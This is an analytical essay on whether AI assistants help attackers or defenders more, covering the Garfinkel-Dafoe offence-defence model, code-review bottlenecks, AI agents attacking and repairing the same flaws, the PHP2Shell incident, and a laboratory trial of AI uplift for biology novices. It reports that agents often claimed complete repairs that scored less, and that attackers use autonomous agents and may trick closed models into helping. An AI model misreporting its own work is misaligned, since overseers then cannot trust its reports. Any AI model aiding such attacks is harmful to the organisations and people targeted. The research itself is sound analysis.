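Researchers call the relative ease of attack and defence the offence-defence balance. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that the term can refer to the incentive to attack, the amount each side spends, the damage done or the difficulty of the task, and expresses doubt that it is useful to judge which side has the overall advantage. It is easier to assess how the balance changes when an assistant makes both sides more productive.

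Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that when both sides invest more, attackers often benefit at first and defenders later. They compare this to building a wall along a border. Half a wall is nearly useless because attackers can walk around it, so finishing the wall far more than doubles its value.

In their model of computer security, a system contains N unknown flaws. An attacker finds A of them and a defender finds D, each at random, and the defender repairs whatever it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

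S = A × (N − D)/N, as long as neither side has found them all.

With ten flaws and equal effort, the number rises to 2.5 and then falls to zero. In the last column, the defender repairs only half of the flaws it finds, an assumption that isn't in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 10 | Usable by the attacker | Usable if the defender repairs half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
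| 3 | 2.1 | 2.55 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 4.55 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 4.95 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

When both sides put in little effort, they rarely find the same flaws, so most of the flaws the attacker finds stay usable. When both put in a lot, the defender finds nearly all the flaws. If their efforts rise equally and the defender repairs only half of the flaws it finds, the number of usable flaws keeps rising until both sides have found everything. It starts to fall before then only if the defender repairs more than half.

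The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. If programmers use assistants to write flawed software faster than defenders can check it, defenders may never come close to finding every flaw. But if attackers and defenders use similar assistants and find the same flaws, defenders gain, because they can repair the flaws that both have found.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* objects that the argument matters in practice only if organisations invest in defence. In the same ten-flaw system, an attacker who finds eight flaws can expect to use 1.6 of them if the defender also finds eight, but 7.2 if the defender still finds only one. A large bank may invest enough to reach the safe end of the table while a small hospital does not.

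Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that are together enough to produce the pattern:

- Full protection at any one point stops an attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully protect every point.
- With less investment, the attacker can find gaps.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition, because interceptors sometimes miss and would get in each other's way if a ship fired enough of them to form a wall. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting and the defender fires one at each missile, then on average two missiles out of ten get through. Out of a hundred, twenty get through, so more investment on both sides helps only the attacker.

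Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work, and there is reason to doubt that biology follows the same pattern as software. Having better AI doesn't help defenders much if their task is harder than the attacker's. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very good model for predicting proteins might not easily find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model.

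### Checking takes longer than writing

A defender who finds a flaw still has to write a fix, test it and install it. If writing takes six hours and testing and installing take four, an assistant that writes ten times faster would cut the total from 10 hours to 4.6. Even if writing were instant, the work would still take four hours. For an attacker who spends nine hours writing a program and one hour trying it out, the same assistant would cut the total from 10 hours to 1.9, making the attacker about five times as fast while the defender becomes about twice as fast.

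*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of bottleneck at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

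In He and colleagues' main estimate, using AI multiplied developers' output by 1.46. Developers started using AI at different times, so the researchers compared each one's output before and after starting, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed. Pull requests per active developer rose by more, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many, but AI probably doesn't account for all of that increase. The size of AI's effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools.

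Reviewers couldn't keep up. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. People also reviewed less carefully. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, and about half got human approval without any comment.

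Quality did not visibly suffer. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The automated reviewers may have been good enough, and much of the human review may have been a formality. Or the damage may not have shown yet. He and his colleagues say their measures miss many defects, and a security flaw may cause no harm for years until someone exploits it.

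This is one company with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, but there are signs of the same pressure elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of ordinary pull requests, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so it may have more to do with who submits the code than with AI itself. Among heavily automated contributors, or "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30 per cent. The same group's rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such tools were in use.

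AI can speed up checking too. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a report that developers at Google used machine-generated edits to deal with 7.5 per cent of reviewers' comments. But it also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to get from first human review to completion.

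How much an AI assistant helps attackers depends partly on how easily they can check its output. A hacker can see within seconds whether a program works, but a novice trying to grow a pathogen may not be able to tell good advice from bad, and each test could take weeks. When checking is hard, the assistant's mistakes can go unnoticed and cause an attack to fail.

### How long do defenders have?

Defenders can be slower than attackers if they start earlier. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner (2025) uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability appears in a few restricted models and when it becomes widely available. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. The preparation need not involve AI. Toner's suggestions include stockpiling protective equipment, screening orders for synthetic DNA and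 planning how to recover from a major cyberattack.

The buffer ends because the cost of reaching any fixed level of AI performance falls quickly, even as the best models get more expensive. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year. At first, governments could control bombs by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She therefore thinks trying to permanently stop a dangerous capability from spreading would be intrusive and ineffective.

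Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) likewise argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which systems exist and who has them gets harder as more companies build advanced AI. They recommend also reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread.

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones gives a rough length for the buffer.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
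|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Computer-security tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Computer-security index | 6 to 7 months |

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February on narrow tasks and one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks. AISI's earlier tests had put the lag behind closed models at 6 to 10 months, so the lag seems to be shrinking, although Epoch's October figure is at the upper end of AISI's range.

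Open models may be further behind closed ones than the four months measured on public tests. According to *How far behind are open models*, these tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months. CAISI, an American government centre that tests AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at computer security than the strongest closed American models.

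The lag is also only a proxy for the buffer. Preparation can start before a closed model's release if its developer or outside experts see the capability coming. Toner's two ways to lengthen the buffer are better forecasting and delaying wide availability, for instance through restricted release. But attackers may not have to wait for an open-weight model if they can trick a closed one into helping. Someone may also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation more dangerous, which would leave no buffer.

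Four to eight months is enough time to write and distribute a software update, but not to build a vaccine factory. Even the fix for metal fatigue in airliners took four years. Defenders who need longer than the buffer have to start work based on a forecast, before anyone has demonstrated the danger. Toner admits that the strategy could fail if AI advances very fast, and she doesn't expect it to work as well against AI systems that escape human control.

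### When does an assistant narrow the gap?

An AI assistant narrows the gap between risk and mitigation if it makes the hazard rate lower than it would otherwise have been. Nobody can observe this effect directly for a rare catastrophe, but it is more likely if the following conditions hold. Evidence could count against each condition.

| Condition | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The assistant helps defenders more than attackers with the step that was holding each of them back | In trials against existing tools, attackers improve at their hardest step while defenders barely improve at theirs |
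| Defenders repair problems as fast as they find them | The backlog of known but unrepaired problems grows |
| Checking keeps pace with production | People and automated tools miss a growing share of flaws that testers plant on purpose |
| The gains reach the least protected | Large firms suffer fewer successful attacks while clinics and small towns suffer more |
| Defences are in place before the capability spreads | Installing them takes longer than the adaptation buffer |

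The conditions matter more in some fields than in others. If an unprotected clinic endangers only itself, protecting other clinics well still reduces the total harm. But the least protected laboratories matter most when any one of them could start a pandemic.

Frequent harms such as fraud and ransomware can also be tested more directly. If assistants favour defenders, losses should be lower in places and periods where people use assistants more, after adjusting for the number of people and machines that could be attacked. For rare catastrophes, the conditions in the table may be all that anyone can measure in time.

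## Who has gained more in computer security?

Computer security is the easiest field in which to test those conditions, because attackers break into systems every day and researchers can have an AI agent both exploit and repair the same flaw. AI now helps both sides find flaws faster. An attacker then needs only an exploit (code or input that takes advantage of the flaw), while defenders have to write a patch that removes the flaw and get every user to install it. Evidence up to November 2026 suggests that attackers have gained more speed than defenders, but there is much weaker evidence on whether they have done more damage.

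### Attack and repair on the same flaws

In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack and repair the same software. A model's training data may include the answers to published flaws, so the researchers built five private test environments. Four used flaws they had investigated themselves, and the fifth used a protocol variant they constructed. Some of the real flaws were still unpatched during the tests.

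Seven systems took part, each combining a model with the software that lets it use tools, and each had up to three hours per task. Scores ran from 0 to 1 with partial credit, and a repair had to leave the program working.

| Environment | Average attack score | Average repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.19 | 0 |
| D0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| D1 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Repair was ahead in two environments and behind in three. In C and D0, no system earned any credit for a repair, although some completed at least part of an attack.

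The result also depended on the system. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 0.60 at attack and 0.22 at repair, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.13 at attack and 0.23 at repair. Safeguards may have lowered some of the attack scores. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, scored 0.59 at attack, almost the same as Opus 5. In a separate run with OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Sol, the repair score was 0.07 higher than the attack score across 15 pairs of tasks, but the attack score was higher once the researchers left out environment A.

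Heldt and colleagues also tested three systems on 209 published flaws in how programs handle memory. An attack succeeded if it reproduced the visible signs of the flaw, such as a crash. A repair succeeded if the patched program could be built and no longer showed those signs.

| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs | Repair minus attack, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
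| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 | −11.0 (−18.0 to −5.0) |
| Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 | −22.5 (−38.0 to −6.8) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 | +6.7 (−1.8 to +15.1) |

GPT-5.3-Codex's lead at repair could be due to chance, because the interval includes zero. Comparing it with the later GPT-5.5, which used the same tools, is more informative. GPT-5.5 succeeded at 40 more attacks but only three more repairs, and it could exploit at least 23 flaws that it could not repair. If every new generation of models improved in this way, attackers would gain more than defenders from each one. But two models can't establish a trend, and the pattern could not continue on the same test, because GPT-5.5 had only eight flaws left to exploit and 31 left to repair.

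Some kinds of flaw are much harder to repair than to attack. In a "use after free" flaw, a program keeps using memory after releasing it. Opus 4.7 exploited all 20 of these flaws and repaired 11. In two sets of cryptographic tasks, however, repair scored higher than attack, by 0.60 and 0.20.

### Repairs that don't hold

A patch can stop one exploit and leave the program open to another. Heldt and colleagues looked at 524 testing intervals in which the original exploit had stopped working. Another exploit succeeded in 92 of them (18 per cent). Some intervals covered unfinished work, so 18 per cent isn't the failure rate of finished patches.

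In another experiment, an attacking agent could read each change that a defending agent made to the code. The attacker won 115 of 117 rounds, but it also won a round if the defender's repair broke the program. The researchers examined only five rounds in detail, so nobody knows how many of the 115 wins were successful attacks.

The agents also judged their own repairs poorly. Of the 12 scored runs in the private environments in which agents claimed a complete repair, nine earned less than full marks. Asking for a structured review of the patch instead of a general one improved the score in only one of nine cases. A maintainer who uses such an agent still has to test its patches, which is the bottleneck that He and colleagues found in ordinary programming.

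Telling agents where in the code to look raised repair scores in three of the five environments. This might favour defenders, who know their own software, but a published patch also shows attackers where to look.

These experiments measure what agents do alone, not uplift. An experienced maintainer working with an agent might repair flaws that defeat the agent by itself, and a professional attacker might turn a crash into a break-in. Heldt and colleagues also chose software they knew well, and they scored attack and repair by different criteria, so a lead of 0.1 in attack is not equivalent to a lead of 0.1 in repair. No agent had to get past a company's alarms or persuade a hospital to restart its servers.

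### More flaws, and more of them under attack

Evidence from real attacks covers some of what the experiments leave out. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), researchers and companies published 5,045 new flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August.

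Google counted 141 flaws that attackers exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose by about two-thirds, from 10.6 to 17.6. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) puts the growth at almost 100 per cent, apparently by comparing August with January rather than 2026 with 2025. The number of exploited flaws that Google rates as high-risk rose from 28 in 2025 to 75 in the first eight months of 2026, or four times as many per month.

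Some of these were zero-days, which Google Threat Intelligence Group defines as flaws that attackers exploit before a patch is publicly available. They rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, but most of the increase came from August, which had 22. The other seven months averaged about 9.

The growth in exploitation is clearer for flaws that already had a patch. If Google's totals include all the zero-days, attackers went from exploiting about three patched flaws a month to about seven. Google's researchers also think most of the growth comes from known flaws. They raise the possibility that AI is making it easier to work out a flaw from its patch.

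A common objection is that more discoveries don't mean more risk. The flaws were in the software before anyone found them, and each one that defenders fix is one fewer for attackers to use. Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23 per cent of the flaws published in 2026. The doubling in published flaws is therefore a poor measure of danger, and citing it alone probably exaggerates the risk.

The objection applies less strongly to the number of exploited flaws, which also rose. But that number doesn't measure how many people were harmed, because a flaw used against one company counts as much as a flaw used against ten thousand. Some of the rise may also be due to investigators getting better at noticing attacks.

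Discovery can help attackers too, especially when the flaw is serious. Half of the flaws that Google identified as probably found by AI would let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, compared with 26 per cent of other flaws. Google says the difference largely reflects where researchers direct their tools. In one case, an AI agent built by Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days after the flaw was published, and five more groups within seven.

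### Days to attack, months to patch

Defenders are much slower than that. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the credit-rating agency Moody's found a median patching time of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and 107 days for flaws with no known exploitation. Known exploitation therefore seems to shorten patching time by less than a fifth.

If organisations install a patch at a steady rate and half of them have it after 87 days, only about 3 per cent would have it after four days, when the first group was exploiting the BeyondTrust flaw. Organisations probably hurry more over the worst flaws, so 3 per cent may be too low for an emergency, but the median would have to fall from 87 days to four for even half of them to be patched in time.

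The Moody's figure comes from data collected in February 2026 on flaws published over the previous two years. It shows how slow patching was, but not whether AI has since made it faster or slower. The four-day figure comes from one case, although there are others like it. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* describes a campaign against hundreds of organisations that began four days after the publication of two flaws in the printer-management program PaperCut. The security company GreyNoise thinks the attackers probably used a language model.

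### PHP2Shell

In October 2026 defenders had a head start of more than two months on a flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites, but attackers still tried to use the flaw before a patch came out. According to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*, the PHP Foundation, which oversees the language, has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors.

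An outside security audit in 2024 found the first of the two flaws. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that it went unfixed because each possible fix might have broken other software or created new problems, the security team worked by consensus, and nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server. Work stopped and restarted for months. Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure* that the foundation later called the delay "a structural failure" and asked the companies that depend on PHP to help pay for its security.

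AI made fixing the flaw urgent. In OpenAI's Patch the Planet initiative, security researchers use the company's models to find and fix flaws. The Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* gives most of the later dates.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 July | The security firm Calif starts examining PHP with OpenAI's tools, at the foundation's request |
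| 11 August | A Calif researcher finds a flaw that attackers could exploit |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempted attack on one of its decoy servers |
| 20 October | Details leak |
| 21 October | PHP releases the patches, a day earlier than planned |
| 26 October | The American cyber-security agency CISA lists both flaws as exploited |

Finding an exploitable flaw in PHP took 12 days, and releasing a patch took another 71. OpenAI attributes the delay to the difficulty of the fix, which required major changes to PHP's core. AI thus sped up discovery far more than repair.

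OpenAI calls the case an example of a "Defender's Window", a period in which defenders can use the strongest models before attackers have anything similar. This is close to Toner's adaptation buffer. Here the window lasted 67 days, from the discovery to the first known exploitation attempt, which came four days before the patches. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the patches were released.

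Tom's Hardware raises the argument that the search for the flaw may not have been worth it, because the flaws might never have been exploitable without AI and so would have been effectively harmless. The attempt on 17 October is the best evidence on this question, but it fits either answer. If the attackers found the flaw independently, defenders needed to find and fix it quickly. If they learned about it from someone who was preparing the patch, the search created the immediate danger. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* says Amazon doesn't know how the attackers got the details so early.

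The damage seems to have been much smaller than people feared. The Metropolitan Police in London, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia took websites offline as a precaution. About three weeks after the patch, IT Pro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported millions of attempted attacks and only a handful of confirmed break-ins. The most serious known campaign took control of 24 firewalls, including two that belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Investigators found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' servers but no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit.

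The toll was low partly because an exploit built for one PHP server rarely works on another. Hacktron found that the strongest closed models could adapt such an exploit to a new target within hours, while the open models it tried could not. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, as AISI estimated, that obstacle could disappear in the first half of 2027. Hacktron sells AI security tools, so it has some interest in making the threat sound serious, but it also reports that successful attacks were rare.

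### When finding outpaces fixing

The PHP case involved one urgent flaw. Most maintainers have a queue of them. If people find flaws at a rate of λ a month and maintainers fix them at a rate of μ, the backlog B grows by the difference:

B(t) = B(0) + (λ − μ)t, as long as some flaws are waiting.

A team that starts with an empty queue might receive 50 reports a month and fix 40. The table shows the queue after a year, and how long a new report would then wait if the team took reports in order.

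| Case | Found per month | Fixed per month | Backlog after a year | Wait for a new report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50 | 40 | 120 | 3 months |
| AI doubles finding | 100 | 40 | 720 | 18 months |
| AI doubles finding and fixing | 100 | 80 | 240 | 3 months |
| AI doubles finding and triples fixing | 100 | 120 | 0 | none |

If only the speed of discovery doubles, each report waits six times as long for a fix. Users get no protection from the additional discoveries until the team can fix more than 40 flaws a month. If the team also fixes twice as many flaws a month, each report still waits three months.

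The number of reports is rising. According to Greig (2026), in *Google*, a news article on the September figures, CISA had counted more than 67,000 new flaws in 2026 by late September, and experts expected 96,000 by the end of the year. Some companies can respond by fixing more flaws. Microsoft broke its own record for the number of security fixes in three consecutive monthly releases, according to Infosecurity Magazine. An organisation with one full-time employee has less capacity to do this.

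False reports lengthen the queue because someone has to check them. Suppose the team has 200 working days a month and needs one day to check a report and four to fix a real flaw. If every report is genuine, it can fix 40 flaws a month. If three false reports arrive with each genuine one, each real flaw takes eight days instead of five, and the team can fix only 25. After the PHP patches came out, hundreds of supposed exploits that didn't work appeared online. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the security community had to check each one. An AI tool that reliably rejected false reports would restore the lost time, but if it also rejected genuine ones, real flaws would go unfixed.

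A long queue of unpatched flaws puts users at greater risk if outsiders learn of them. While only the maintainers know about a flaw, users are no worse off than before anyone found it. But AI has made such secrets harder to keep. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who maintains the compiler of the programming language OCaml. Madhavapeddy says his AI agents could find a flaw before the public patch, just from knowing roughly what it was about. Open-source projects usually keep a flaw secret among a few developers while they prepare a patch, and that may stop working if a rumour is enough to find the flaw.

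Small projects may also lack the best tools for defence. According to a reader's comment below Schneier's post, Madhavapeddy complained that maintainers of small projects don't have access to the strongest models. He asked for access through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders.

### Attackers who use agents

AI has mostly made familiar attacks faster rather than creating new kinds. In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, says attackers are still going after known problems that nobody has fixed, but with much greater speed and scale. One exception is a zero-day exploit that Hultquist's group reported earlier in 2026, the first it believed criminals had developed with AI. The criminals planned to use it against many targets at once.

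In the newest evidence, published on 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that criminals and suspected state spies have started using agents built for authorised security testing. According to Help Net Security, Google also found a server on which an automated system turned newly released patches into attacks and launched them with no person involved. Its operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. On 13 November, the FBI had warned that attackers had been using one of these testing agents against banks, hospitals, energy companies and government bodies since at least August.

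So far these agents are fast, but they produce unusual traffic and leave recognisable traces in code, which makes them easier to catch. Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months of its report, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. Google sells security services, so it isn't a neutral forecaster, but people can check this prediction by the middle of May 2027.

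Moody's thinks the remaining barriers to such attacks, including the high cost of computing and limited access to the best models, are probably temporary. Some criminals already avoid the cost by breaking into companies' cloud accounts and using AI at the companies' expense. The fraudulent charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day, and in the worst cases they reached $1 million. Moody's also warns that cheaper attacks could make smaller companies worth targeting, as in the earlier example of the fraudster's letters.

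Moody's notes that no known criminal or state campaign had matched the scale of the AI companies' own testing accidents. AI attacks could be rare because attackers have yet to master the tools, or because stolen passwords and old flaws still work well enough.

### Will defenders catch up?

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model suggests that attackers gain first and defenders later, once defenders have found nearly all the flaws. A reader of Schneier's blog asked how many years a project would have to spend doing nothing but fixing security problems before AI stopped finding them faster than the maintainers could deal with them.

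If the number of flaws is limited, the queue of flaws found but not yet fixed gives a rough answer. Suppose a program has 1,000 unknown flaws. People using AI find a tenth of the remaining unknown flaws each month, and the team fixes 40 a month. The queue grows at first because people find about 100 flaws a month, but discoveries slow down as fewer flaws remain. The queue peaks at about 230 after nine months and is empty after about 22 months, when the program has about 110 flaws left.

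Without AI, people might find only 1 per cent of the remaining flaws each month. The team would never have a backlog, but after 22 months the program would still contain about 800 flaws. When defenders find flaws faster, the program therefore has fewer of them at every point, even while the backlog is growing. The first months are dangerous because attackers can use similar tools to find the hundreds of flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

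This good outcome requires programmers not to add flaws faster than the team can fix them. If they add 50 a month and the team fixes 40, the backlog never clears, however good the tools for finding flaws are. In the long run, people can only find flaws as fast as programmers create them, so progress depends on whether fixing keeps up with new mistakes. AI might help by checking code before release, but it also adds software that needs checking. Google counted more than 1,500 published flaws in AI-related programs in 2026, although attackers are known to have exploited only a handful.

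The good outcome also requires someone to fix the flaws. For abandoned software, μ is zero, and every flaw found remains. A large part of the internet is in this position. Tom's Hardware reports that nearly 73 per cent of PHP installations were running versions that were no longer officially supported when the October flaws came out. About 7.7 per cent of PHP sites were still on version 5, which lost support in 2018. The owners of unsupported installations couldn't simply install the official patch, but some had another one, because some Linux distributions add security fixes to old versions themselves.

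The same tools could therefore make a browser with a large security team safer and an old website more dangerous. An average over all software would not show this difference.

Owners of old systems can protect them without a patch. Most of the confirmed PHP break-ins involved firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet, and closing them off would have blocked that route. A website owner can move to a hosting company that installs updates automatically. But somebody has to remember that the system exists, and a home router whose maker no longer supports it will keep every flaw found in it until its owner unplugs it.

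## Who has gained more in biology?

Both attack and defence are slower in biology than in software, where anyone can copy an exploit in seconds and a patch can reach millions of machines overnight. A biological attacker has to obtain materials and keep something alive, which takes equipment and hands-on skill. Defenders have to run clinical trials, build factories and get vaccines or masks to people. An AI assistant can shorten the planning, but not the time cells take to grow.

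However, the delays don't affect both sides equally. A contagious germ copies itself, whereas people have to manufacture and deliver every dose of vaccine. Physical work therefore slows attackers mainly before an attack and defenders mainly after it has begun.

### Wider access and a higher ceiling

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of AI tool that could make biological weapons more dangerous. Large language models can give untrained people knowledge that once took years to acquire, so they mainly widen access. Biological design tools, which are trained on biological data such as protein sequences and propose new molecules, may increase the worst harm an attack could do.

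Wider access adds potential attackers, as in Sotos's model, and a higher ceiling increases the damage each successful attack can do. If ten people could each start an outbreak that kills a thousand, giving a hundred people that ability would raise expected deaths tenfold, and so would making each outbreak ten times as deadly. But only a higher ceiling makes an existential catastrophe more likely, because a hundred small outbreaks would not end civilisation.

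Biologists have used AI to design working viruses that don't infect people. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes work by Stanford University and the Arc Institute in which AI composed complete genomes, and 16 of the designs became viruses that infect and kill the bacterium *E. coli*. The result doesn't show that the same tools could design a human disease, which would have to get past an immune system and spread from person to person.

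Sandbrink warned that the two kinds of tool might converge, letting people without training use the design tools. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) tested whether language models could operate protein design software, and its results suggest that the strongest models reduce the expertise needed for significant parts of the work. However, the models had help with planning, and the tests did not measure how much further a human novice would get with their help.

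### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on wider access comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026). The study gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, access to a well-equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. A random half could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other half had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone worked alone, with a harmless virus, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial tested how much they could help, not how well their safeguards worked.

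Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Models made no detectable difference to this main result.

Because so few participants finished, that result leaves a wide range of possibilities open. The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The models might have cut the rate from 6.6 per cent to about a quarter of that, or raised it to about 17 per cent. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

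Hong and colleagues chose the size of their trial expecting 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group to finish. So few people finished that, they calculate, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. By a standard approximation, an 80 per cent chance would have required about 320 people in each group. The trial does make a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase, unlikely.

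The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found fivefold uplift. The risk presumably rises by less than the uplift because novices are only one possible source of such an outbreak, alongside trained attackers and laboratory accidents.

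The individual tasks suggest that models helped a little. Among people with models, 69 per cent succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55 per cent of those without, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They then pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that a typical task was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed with AI, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with no effect. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result they had planned to report.

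The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. But a determined person could take longer than eight weeks and would have newer models.

### Good answers, poor results

The small effect surprised people because models do so well on written tests. In early 2025, before the trial began, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

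Novices get only part of this knowledge out of a model. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that, on the same kind of questions, experts averaged 22 per cent, novices with a model scored 28 per cent, and the latest models working alone scored 55 to 61 per cent. Having a novice use the model seems to have cut its score by about half, though the novices may have used weaker models than the top scorers. Even so, models help novices far more with computer-based biology tasks than they did in the laboratory. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on such tasks as novices with only the internet.

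A common explanation is tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by doing something and can't easily write down. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and by failing many times. Even moving small amounts of liquid accurately takes practice. If this is the main obstacle, improving written advice won't remove it.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, replies that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. People can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, while learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. The paper accepts that expert judgement is a real barrier. The trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the novices without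 AI learned to grow cells with no teacher, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard, but hardly anyone completed the whole sequence.

Another, simpler explanation is that the models gave bad advice. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They looked at a task that began with choosing materials and a method, which people could do on a computer before starting any lab work.

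| People in the model group | Number |
|---|---|
| Requested materials for the task | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people as choosing correctly because the materials they requested included the right ones. On that count, only 21 per cent of the people who got through the planning went on to succeed at the hands-on work. On the new count, the figure is 41 per cent, and about half of the 60 had failed before hands-on skill could make a difference.

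This changes what the trial implies about later models, because new models give better advice but don't improve users' muscle memory. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they identified, and they expect future trials to find more uplift. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by November 2026, so the size of any increase is unknown.

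*BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), which asked models to plan complete pieces of similar laboratory work, gives reason not to expect too much. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, with an overall score of 30.6 per cent, but after ten attempts it had not solved 14 of the 50 planning tasks. Most failures were near misses that an experienced biologist would have caught, but a novice might get one good plan among ten and be unable to tell which it was.

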